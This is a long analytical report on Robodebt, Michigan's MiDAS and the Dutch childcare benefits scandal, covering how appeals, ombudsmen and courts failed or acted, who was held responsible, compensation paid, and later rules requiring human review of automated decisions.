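A ruling in May 2018 came closer to having a wider effect. Human Services referred it to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security law. Social Services dropped an appeal after a government lawyer pointed out that it would make the question of legality public. But the ruling and an article by Carney prompted its officials to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm sent draft advice concluding that the law did not permit the use of averaging to determine what a person was entitled to. Social Services paid the invoice but never acted on the advice or had it finalised.

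### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme without waiting for a formal appeal, but could only recommend changes. Glenn reported that the office received 241 complaints about online debts between November 2016 and January 2017. The total had reached 331 by the end of March, according to an answer from the office published by the Parliament of Australia.

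Few people complained to the Ombudsman's office about Robodebt. In 2016 the department sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the online system, about 380 for every complaint the office had received by March 2017. The office still acted quickly, and by 10 January 2017, about four months after the system's full release, it had opened an investigation that covered the scheme's legality.

In 2014 Social Services' own lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Its officials did not mention this advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The officials then obtained new advice from one of the same lawyers, who wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort". She cited no legislation or case that allowed this.

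In February Macleod asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official, decided to send only the new advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. But Human Services had given Macleod the February 2015 proposal to ministers, which mentioned a need for new legislation. Macleod asked Social Services again, and on 1 March it sent both pieces of advice.

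It explained the contradiction by claiming that Human Services had changed the scheme after 2014 to let recipients correct the tax data. This was false, because the proposal had included that opportunity from the start. Human Services also withheld documents. When the Royal Commission showed Macleod emails warning that the scheme might be illegal, she said she had never seen them.

These deceptions explain only part of the Ombudsman's failure. His office had the 2014 advice for almost six weeks before it published its report on 10 April. It could have demanded the missing documents, required officials to explain the contradiction or sought its own legal advice. Instead, it gave substantial weight to a letter from the secretary of Social Services, who wrote without checking that the scheme complied with the law.

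The office also seems not to have known about the tribunal's rulings. It sent its draft report to Social Services on 10 March, two days after Carney's first decision. If the tribunal had published that decision, the investigators would have had an independent answer to the question officials were avoiding.

In the final report, Glenn accepted that the debts raised by the Department of Human Services (DHS) were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time of the decision. A debt could be accurate in this sense even if the person owed nothing. In the earlier example of the woman who worked for half the year, the software correctly calculated a debt of A$2,600 from the information it had, but she owed nothing. Glenn did warn that incomplete information could affect the amount of a debt.

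Ministers and officials nevertheless cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate. Michael Keenan, who became minister for human services in December 2017, received a briefing that misrepresented its conclusions. The department agreed to all eight of Glenn's recommendations, which included clearer letters and more help for recipients. These changes made it easier for recipients to respond but left averaging in place.

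Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, included a section on legality in a draft follow-up report in February 2019. Leon wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that commenting on it could influence a pending court case. Five days later, Manthorpe agreed to remove the section.

On 27 March government lawyers advised Leon's department that the woman who had brought that case had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe. On 3 April Manthorpe announced in a statement (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019) that the departments had made "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

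### The Federal Court cases

Madeleine Masterton brought her case on 4 February 2019, and five days later Human Services recalculated her debt. After receiving legal advice in March, the department chose to use other evidence to reduce her debt to nothing, in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend averaging in court. The government also tried to avoid a ruling on averaging after Deanna Amato sued in June.

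Cancelling debts had worked well in the tribunal, where most people presumably wanted only to be rid of them. But Masterton and Amato were also asking the court to decide whether the method was lawful, so cancelling their debts did not remove the threat to the scheme.

The lawyers had also recommended seeking further advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General. Preparing and delivering the request took five months. On 24 September, the department received the Solicitor-General's opinion that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but Leon did not tell the minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October. Social Services received the opinion on 7 November. Robert announced the end of debts based solely on averaging on 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion first arrived.

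Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that other checks should have stopped Robodebt "long before the Federal Court found it unlawful". That criticism of the other checks is fair, but the statement overstates the court's direct role. Robert made his announcement shortly before the court issued the orders that both sides had agreed to in Amato's case. The lawsuits worked mainly by forcing the government to get an authoritative opinion that it could not easily ignore.

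### Appeals and federal oversight in Michigan

Most people MiDAS accused never appealed. By August 2017, the appeals process had resolved 4,955 cases, while 62,784 findings had gone unchallenged. Even counting the roughly 8,500 cases that the agency took back from the appeal queue, claimants had appealed fewer than one in five findings.

Some, like Cole and Davison, learned of the accusations only after the 30-day limit. It is unclear how many others did, but the effect of late or missing notices can be estimated with a simple calculation:

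**Share of false findings corrected** = chance of learning in time × chance of appealing × chance of winning

Suppose that half of those wrongly accused learn of the finding in time, 40 percent of these appeal, and 90 percent of the appeals succeed. Only 18 percent of the false findings are corrected (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9). Perfect judges would raise the figure to just 20 percent. (All three rates are invented.)

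The agency could still have learned from the fraud appeals it lost, but managers may not have recognised those losses as a warning. It also lost most appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, so they may have thought losing was normal. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS despite the bad publicity, though she said there were times when they had "a hiccup here or there".

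Warnings from her staff led Moffett-Massey to switch off automatic decisions in August 2015. By then the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, was reviewing the agency's practices. On 4 September one of the department's administrators told her that every finding of fraud required a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system".

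Moffett-Massey disagreed, replying a week later that her staff had spent "countless hours combing through a variety of regulatory and governance manuals" without finding any such limit. She had already stopped the practice, but perhaps defended it because conceding the point would have cast doubt on tens of thousands of existing findings. Judge Lawson recounted the request and her reply in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

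In November 2015 the federal department formally found that automatic fraud decisions had violated federal regulations. The agency again replied that it could find no restriction on such decisions. Stephen Geskey drafted the reply, despite his own objections to the logic trees.

The federal review set a rule for every case, which no appeal had done, though it did not directly cause the shutdown. The department also disallowed averaged wages, which explains many of the agency's later reversals.

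Michigan's auditor general found in an April 2016 audit that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud, FOX 17 reported. These problems could persist after the software stopped deciding cases, because an examiner could also accuse someone without explaining why or looking for more evidence.

The auditors and the federal department could act without waiting for a claimant to receive a notice and object to it. But stopping new automatic findings did not cancel the old ones, and the agency, under political pressure, took another two years to finish re-examining them. The class action took even longer. The claimants sued in 2017, and in March 2021 Lawson ruled that the agency's forms had not adequately told people that it suspected them of fraud.

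### The Dutch Ombudsman and the Council of State

The Dutch National Ombudsman warned about the treatment of benefit recipients well before the scandal became national news. In 2013 he described the harm that government debt collection could cause, and in 2015 he called on the benefits office to take individual circumstances into account. His August 2017 report on the CAF 11 case examined how officials had treated one group of families.

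The Ombudsman also found serious problems with objections, the first step in challenging a decision. The benefits office sometimes took several years to deal with them and made it difficult for parents to apply for childcare benefit again in the meantime. As a result, a family with a valid objection could go years without the money it needed for childcare.

Like his Australian counterpart, the Ombudsman could not order the office to change its decisions. His findings gave critics in parliament better evidence, but for a long time only a few members pursued the matter. The government also withheld information from them.

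The Dutch Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes, held that the law required the office to reclaim the whole benefit when a parent had not met all the conditions. Some lower courts, including Rotterdam's in 2013, read the law more leniently, but the Council consistently overruled their decisions.

A lower court might find it excessive to reclaim €14,400 from the low-income family in the earlier example over a €100 shortfall, but the office could appeal to the Council and win. It could then cite the Council's judgment as proof that the law left it no choice. More appeals by parents would not have solved this problem, since each appeal they lost strengthened the office's position.

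On 23 October 2019 the Council reversed its position in two judgments. It held that the office could decide how much to reclaim and had to ensure that the consequences for a parent were not disproportionate to the purpose of the decision. The office could therefore ask the family in the example for much less than €14,400. The new reading also applied to other parents, a general effect that the Ombudsman's reports had lacked.

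Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the same text could support both the harsh reading and the milder one. This weakens the argument that judges had no alternative. But parliament bears some responsibility because it had left out a hardship clause, which would have explicitly allowed exceptions when the rules produced an unreasonable result. The Council of State, which also advises on legislation, had warned that leaving it out could cause grave injustices.

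In a 2021 report on its own conduct, the Council acknowledged that parents had gone too long without the legal protection they could expect from the highest administrative court, and that it had failed to recognise the wider failures in the benefits office. Its president said judges had focused too much on keeping the law consistent and had not done justice to people's actual circumstances.

Consistency made the original mistake harder to correct, because every strict ruling became a reason for the next. It was still a reasonable aim, since parents with similar cases should get similar judgments. A senior judge at the Council later remarked that the lower courts had offered little resistance, but they had less reason to resist once the Council had shown that it would overrule them.

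### How long a general correction took

The table shows the delay between an early opportunity to recognise the problem and a change that affected everyone in a similar position. The starting points are not strictly comparable, because a court ruling is a clearer warning than the opening of an investigation.

| Check | Early opportunity | General change | Delay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
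| Australian tribunal | Carney's ruling, March 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years 8 months | Helped prompt legal advice that officials shelved |
| Australian Ombudsman | Investigation, January 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years 10 months | Improved letters, but helped ministers defend averaging |
| Australian Federal Court | Masterton's case, February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Led to the Solicitor-General's opinion |
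| Michigan appeals | Findings from October 2013 | August 2015 | Up to 22 months | No clear role in the shutdown |
| US Department of Labor | Review in 2015 | August to November 2015 | Less than a year | Ruled out automatic fraud decisions |
| Dutch Ombudsman | CAF 11 report, August 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 2 months | Supplied evidence to critics |
| Dutch courts | Rotterdam's milder approach, 2013 | October 2019 | About 6 years | The highest court blocked the change, then made it |

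The faster checks examined the method itself. Masterton's lawyers challenged income averaging, and the US Department of Labor considered whether software could decide at all that someone had committed fraud. An agency could not fully answer either challenge by correcting one person's file. The Dutch courts could also make general rulings, but these prolonged the harm while the highest court interpreted the law too strictly.

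Michigan's agency could have found the problem without waiting for appeals by re-examining a random sample of the software's fraud findings. In a sample of 200, it would have reversed about 170 if 85 percent had failed, as in the final review. The margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points. At five hours a case, checking the sample would have taken one examiner about six months.

A similar sample would probably have changed less in Australia. Human Services already knew from its pilots that most people did not respond, and its lawyers had found no grounds to appeal Carney's first ruling. Senior officials had enough information to question the scheme in 2017, but they kept some of it from the Ombudsman and never tested their position in a public appeal.

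## Who was held responsible, and what was repaid

The official inquiries mostly blamed the people who designed, approved and defended the schemes, not the officers who handled individual cases. Few of the people blamed faced any penalty. The governments have repaid large sums, but thousands of Dutch parents and Robodebt claimants were still waiting for compensation in late 2026.

### The findings against Australian officials

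In the preface to her 2023 report, which Tasmanian Times reprinted, Commissioner Holmes criticised the lengths to which public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide Robodebt's lack of a legal basis. But she thought governments set the culture in which officials work. She wrote that politicians on both sides had encouraged hostility to welfare recipients, although the evidence showed very little fraud.

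The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 shows how officials and ministers shared the blame. A month earlier, the department had told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The Cabinet version said that none was needed, left out averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as before. It still planned the same number of reviews and projected only slightly lower savings. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. Most of Cabinet therefore approved the scheme without knowing its main defect. Scott Morrison had less excuse because he had signed the earlier document.

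In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former secretaries of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Both had left the public service, and the government could fine or demote only current employees.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, the department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, its general manager for business integrity Mark Withnell, and two senior officials at Social Services, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert. In its March 2026 report, the Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing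 the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The Commission sent neither case to prosecutors. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the key admissions came from the Commission's own investigation, and prosecutors cannot legally use them. This limit often applies to investigators who can compel answers.

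Although Campbell was cleared of corruption, the public service inquiry had found that she repeatedly broke the code of conduct, which officials can do through carelessness as well as dishonesty. Halbert's clearance is harder to explain, because the Royal Commission had found that she knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman "and/or had the effect of misleading" his office. That wording also covers people who mislead without meaning to, which may account for some of the difference between the two findings.

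The anti-corruption investigation is open to several objections. In June 2024, the Commission refused to investigate, arguing that it was unlikely to add to the Royal Commission's findings. The anti-corruption Commission's official watchdog then criticised its head for not fully withdrawing from the decision despite his connection with one of the six. An independent reviewer reversed the refusal, and a deputy commissioner began work in April 2025, 21 months after the referrals. The deputy commissioner and the investigators heard more than 40 witnesses, but in private.

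The report is also too narrow to establish who was to blame for the false debts, because the Commission examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the scheme as a whole. The Commission made no recommendations because it considered that changes following the Royal Commission should be enough to prevent similar deception. In its defence, it published its reasons at length, and a court could not fairly convict people on inadmissible evidence.

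### Suing Michigan and suing its officials

Claimants in Michigan filed two kinds of lawsuit. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, they sued the agency in state court. Michigan's constitution guarantees due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond before the government takes a person's property. The main question was whether people could claim damages from the state for violating that right.

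The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in July 2022 that courts could award damages against the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or the legislature had already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should decide when the state has to pay. The ruling led to the $20 million settlement in January 2024.

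Unlike the Bauserman claimants, those in the federal Cahoo lawsuit had to prove which official was at fault, because federal law generally does not allow people to claim damages from a state in this way. They sued 19 agency employees and three contractors. By 2023 the only employees still being sued were Sharon Moffett-Massey, the former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had run the policy group. The district court wanted a jury to decide whether they were responsible for the defective forms.

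The appeals court stopped this in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). It relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from claims for damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 the same court had let the case continue because the claimants alleged that the agency had cut off benefits without a hearing. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1970 that a government must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments.

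The evidence later showed that the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency took their money months or years afterwards, and they could have appealed in the meantime. The majority knew of no earlier case in which a court had clearly ruled against such a process, so it granted immunity without deciding whether the forms were unconstitutional.

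Judge Batchelder disagreed about when the harm occurred. She thought the agency violated the claimants' rights as soon as it found them guilty, because the finding imposed a debt and barred them from future benefits. Only the vague questionnaire had come before the finding. She noted that qualified immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law", and thought a jury could find that even this did not protect the two officials. Moffett-Massey had refused Geskey's advice to abolish the logic trees, and both had continued to defend automatic findings.

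Batchelder's view fits the claimants' experience better. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the notice unanswered, so even people who received one had trouble getting help. The majority accepted that the telephone service might "bring shame to the Agency". But nobody had produced evidence linking the two officials to the telephones or the returned letters, and the law made supervisors liable only for their own conduct. Claims against two contractors, FAST and CSG, were still pending at the time.

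The agency's leadership changed too late to count as accountability for MiDAS. According to Carr, Governor Gretchen Whitmer began replacing the agency's leaders in 2021, after the director, Steve Gray, resigned in 2020. An earlier director, Moffett-Massey, had left in January 2017.

### Political consequences in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges for an "unparalleled wrong". It especially criticised Eric Wiebes, the former junior finance minister responsible for benefits. According to DutchNews.nl, the committee found that he had known that officials were treating parents as a group, that the parents lacked legal protection and that the consequences were disproportionate. It also found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong information.

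The cabinet resigned four weeks later, acknowledging a collective failure, but most of those involved continued their careers. Wiebes left immediately, while Prime Minister Mark Rutte and most of his ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the election that March, and he formed another government in January 2022.

The second inquiry, in February 2024, looked further back and blamed more people. It criticised journalists and members of parliament for encouraging each other to demand tougher action on fraud, Dutch News reported. This helps explain why officials adopted such harsh rules, but when an inquiry blames most of the country's institutions, nobody in particular has much reason to fear punishment.

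The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance ministry, which is responsible for the Tax Administration, €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. It fined the ministry another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the fraud register, FSV. The fines publicly marked the conduct as illegal but had little financial effect, since the money went from one part of the state to another.

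There was no criminal case. In May 2020 the ministry reported its own Tax Administration to prosecutors for possible discrimination and for possibly demanding money that officials knew people did not owe. In January 2021 prosecutors decided not to open an investigation. They saw no grounds for suspecting officials of these offences, and the Tax Administration, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution.

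### What the governments repaid

The table shows the main refunds and compensation payments. Refunds return money an agency should never have taken, while compensation is meant to make up for harm the agency caused, such as a lost home or years of anxiety.

| Payment | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | A$746 million | About 381,000 |
| First Robodebt settlement, paid in 2022 | About A$112 million | Members of the class action |
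| Second Robodebt settlement, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 |
| Michigan refunds, 2017 | Nearly $21 million | People with reversed findings |
| Michigan settlement, 2024 | $20 million | About 3,000 |
| Dutch compensation after first checks and full assessments, to end of 2025 | Over €1.7 billion | 43,753 recognised victims |

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records about A$112 million in payments to class members in 2022 under the first Robodebt settlement. News reports often give a much higher figure for that settlement. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, for example, puts it at A$1.8 billion, most of which must therefore have been refunds and cancelled debts.

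Gordon Legal, the law firm running the class action, appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed more about what officials knew. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland blamed "the heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". This account is narrower than that of Holmes, who also put much of the blame on public servants.

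The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a settlement total of A$548.5 million, including A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment after those costs will be around A$3,800. People who accept a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

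Few people registered compared with the 381,000 who received refunds, although the two groups may not match exactly. Class members had to register by a deadline to get anything. Some probably decided it was not worth the trouble, but others may have missed the notice, as many had missed the original letters. The scheme had harmed people by treating a failure to reply as an answer. The government already knew whom it had refunded and could have paid them without asking them to register.

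In Michigan, the settlement works out at about $6,700 a person before any legal fees. Carr reports that the claimants will get back more than the agency had wrongly demanded from them, but she also describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and credit problems that continued for years. The roughly 3,000 people in the settlement are a small share of those the agency accused.

The Dutch government has paid far more per person. Recognised parents received €40,400 on average after a full assessment, and about 60 percent received the minimum of €30,000, according to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, roughly four times the compensation in the table. That total also covers debts, further damages, practical support and staff.

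The operation has repeated some of the faults of the office it was meant to make up for. In a quick first check, officials failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom they later accepted as victims, about a third of the total. Courts set the office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

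The full assessments are almost finished, but many parents have claimed for additional damage, such as lost income. Over 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. Parents can use an online service, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that four in five choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long.

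SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years. The state secretary has set up a task force to speed up the work.

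Others object that the scheme has been too generous. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office stopped because they had not answered its letters. If the office could not show that it had sent the letters, this could count in the parents' favour. It later became possible to check more of the office's postal records.

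The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded, and that officials had usually considered several things together. This is a good argument, especially since caseworkers had often failed to send the required reminder. But she also said that nobody could count the parents concerned without assessing them all again, which she refused to do. If so, she cannot show that NRC's figure is wrong. Sparing many parents another demand for old documents has probably meant that some others received money they should not have.

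Parents who want their additional damage calculated individually must still show that the scandal caused it and how large it was. Their children may have claims too. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, Dutch News reported. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one parent's children, who had brought the case themselves, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

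### Whether nominal review hides responsibility

Nominal review can make it hard to say who is responsible for a decision. In Deanna Amato's case, the officer who raised the debt was following instructions from managers who had never seen her file. Ministers could cite the Ombudsman's report, but the Ombudsman had relied partly on assurances from senior officials. Each of them could say, with some truth, that someone else had made the decision or checked it.

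Nominal human review can also make a junior employee look responsible. The court record names Chris Corey as the examiner who decided Michelle Davison's case, although he was following the agency's rules.

But it was just as hard to hold officials responsible when no officer had looked at a case. The majority in the Cahoo appeal wrote that they would have ruled the same way if employees had carried out every step, because "technology has nothing to do with it". The claimants lost because they could not connect two particular officials to a clear breach of the law.

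The records often showed who had made the important choices. Morrison authorised the development of Robodebt, Moffett-Massey kept the logic trees and Wilson decided which legal advice to send the Ombudsman. Laws that penalised a bad choice were much harder to find. The two Australian corruption findings concern what Withnell and Wilson told other officials, not the harm to recipients. Someone who had proposed the same unfair scheme and been honest about it would probably have escaped a corruption finding.

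Claims against the state avoid this difficulty, which is why they have produced nearly all the money. They are the better way to compensate people, but taxpayers bear the cost, and an official who expects to have left the job before the state pays has little to lose.

Front-line staff largely escaped formal blame, but some people who objected say they suffered for it. A Services Australia employee alleged that the agency had threatened her because she took part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Michigan's unemployment agency began sending its reasons for fraud findings to the judges who heard benefit appeals, without showing those reasons to the claimants. Batchelder wrote that when some of the judges expressed concern, the agency removed them from fraud cases.

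Sandra Palmen, the Dutch state secretary now in charge of compensation, was a lawyer at the benefits office in 2017. She advised that the office had treated the parents in the CAF 11 case wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

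## Rules for human review adopted since, and whether they would work

Most rules adopted since these scandals require a person to take part in the decision. That would have prevented MiDAS's overnight fraud findings. It would have helped Michelle Davison and Deanna Amato less, because officers handled their cases and followed instructions that led to the wrong result. Amato needed a rule about what evidence could prove a debt, and Davison needed a rule that failing to reply did not count as fraud.

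### Michigan's settlement and fraud law

In 2015 the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused claimants sued Michigan's unemployment agency in federal court over MiDAS, in a case known as *Zynda*. They did not seek damages, and the two sides settled in February 2017, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the terms of the agreement. The agency would make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and make sure it could tell which week an employer's wage records referred to. It would also keep revising its forms and delay collection while someone appealed a fraud finding. The agency said it had been doing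 most of this since 2015.

These terms address the known failures fairly well. If staff had made all reasonable attempts to contact Davison, they would have sent her the questionnaire again when she phoned with a new address. A paper notice would have given a second warning to people who rarely checked their online accounts, though it would not have helped Kristen Mendyk, whose post went to her old address.

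The agency was slower to change how it collected money. Bridge Michigan reported that on 3 February 2017, the day after the settlement, the agency took $196.36 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker. A federal judge had ordered it three weeks earlier to suspend collection in such cases.

One late deduction could be an administrative lag, but the same problem returned on a larger scale during the pandemic. The agency later agreed to pay $55 million to workers it had ordered to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals, according to WWJ's *Court approves $55 million lawsuit settlement between Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, workers*. The court gave final approval in May 2025, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). These cases were not limited to fraud, so the agency may not have broken the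 Zynda terms, but it had still demanded repayment from people who were disputing the debt.

The state legislature went further than the settlement. It passed a law 108 to 0 in the House and 37 to 0 in the Senate, and Governor Snyder signed it on 31 December 2016, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016). The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* now bars the agency from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was willful or intentional.

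The word "solely" is a weak point. When a claimant did not reply, MiDAS relied on both the discrepancy and the lack of a reply, so the agency could have argued that it had not relied solely on the discrepancy. The duty to examine the facts mostly fixes this weakness, and would have made the overnight "batch" findings unlawful.

The section might not have helped Davison, because an examiner swore that he had decided her case. A court could well hold that an examiner who treats silence as fraud has not determined anything independently, but someone would have to challenge the decision in court. The section does not require examiners to record why they concluded that a claimant meant to deceive, so a file like Davison's could still appear to comply.

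The same act contains a simpler rule that is probably more useful. For benefit years from May 2017, the agency cannot establish fraud from unreported earnings unless it has weekly wage information from the employer. The rule doesn't depend on how carefully an examiner reads the file, and an auditor can easily check whether the record is there. Averaged wages had caused most of the agency's reversals in staff-handled cases by May 2017. But the rule would not have helped Davison or Patti Jo Cahoo, because their cases concerned why they had left a job.

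Legislators also reduced what a wrong finding costs a claimant. By August 2025, the penalty for a first false statement equaled the overpayment, down from as much as four times that amount. Under this rule, Cahoo's penalty would fall from $28,380 to $7,095.

### The system that replaced MiDAS

MiDAS lasted until November 2026. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte in April 2023 for a replacement, then called UFACTS, according to its *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The agency's director had expected the new system to take two years.

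By then the agency had also made the opposite mistake. During the pandemic it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster, and state auditors estimated that it paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, Bridge Michigan reported. The auditors asked for "improved human intervention" in the agency's next system. An agency can therefore have too little human review when it pays people as well as when it accuses them, and a rule that covers only accusations would not address the payments.

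Michigan's new unemployment system, MiUI, went live on 9 November 2026. The agency intends it to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims (Briscoe 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). This is a sensible use of staff if the software can identify complex claims. Robodebt's software could not, since it automatically raised debts against people who confirmed a correct annual total.

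Claimants now certify their claims every week instead of every two weeks, which should make it easier to match what they report with employers' weekly records. But they can no longer certify or file a new claim by phone, which may make it harder for those who struggle with websites to deal with the agency. These claimants are also among the most likely to miss a message. It is too early to judge how MiUI treats suspected fraud.

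### Australia's unfinished law

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations directly about automation. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review of a decision, and departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation. It also said departments should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

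Publishing the business rules would have been the most useful of these measures. An outside expert who read in July 2016 that the software would spread annual earnings over every fortnight could have worked out the woman's false A$2,600 debt on paper. A clearer route to review would have added less, because people could already go to the tribunal, and the department accepted its losses there and carried on. An auditor might have stopped the scheme, but the Ombudsman already had the power to investigate it, and officials misled his office.

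Several of the Commission's less prominent recommendations deal more directly with what went wrong:

- Any proposal for a new policy should state whether it needs new legislation, and officials should attach the legal advice. In 2015 Cabinet was told that Robodebt needed none.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-instance social security decisions with significant legal conclusions. Terry Carney's rulings against averaging stayed private.
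- Department heads and staff should have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman.
- Managers should have a process for responding to front-line staff, which Colleen Taylor could have used when she reported that officers had to ignore evidence.

These measures would have made it harder for senior officials to keep using a method after others had found it unlawful, but none of them requires a person to review individual case files.

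The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle and committed to developing a framework, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). It refused to act on the Commission's closing observation, which called for ending the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. It promised only to consider an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

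Nearly three years later, the law was still a plan. In July 2026 the government said the Attorney-General would lead the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*) and listed the framework among its AI priorities (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*).

In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require risk assessments, explanations for the people affected and a public register of systems, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The Ombudsman would audit the systems. Bills from outside the government rarely pass in Australia.

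Chaney's bill would also require that a human be able to override high-risk automation. This may achieve little without a rule about the instructions staff are given. Under Robodebt, officers could change a debt in the computer, but in Amato's case the department had told them when to apply averaged income.

A narrower change, an amendment to the Privacy Act, will require agencies from 10 December 2026 to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or help to make. This may help someone who already suspects a computer error, but an agency need not tell a person that software decided their case.

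### Benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework

A newer Australian case is a test of whether agencies learned from Robodebt before a law required them to change. Many unemployed people must complete tasks called mutual obligations, such as applying for jobs, to keep their income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and Services Australia enforce these obligations through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies heavily on automation.

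In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over some cancellations and required them to consider a person's circumstances before ending a payment. The employment department had developed the change, but the agencies did not update their policies and computer systems to match. They cancelled the payments of 964 people under the old approach before stopping in July 2024.

In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful. The agencies' quality checks had missed the error, and the agencies were slow to pause all cancellations after discovering it. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department's secretary was satisfied that the system complied with the law.

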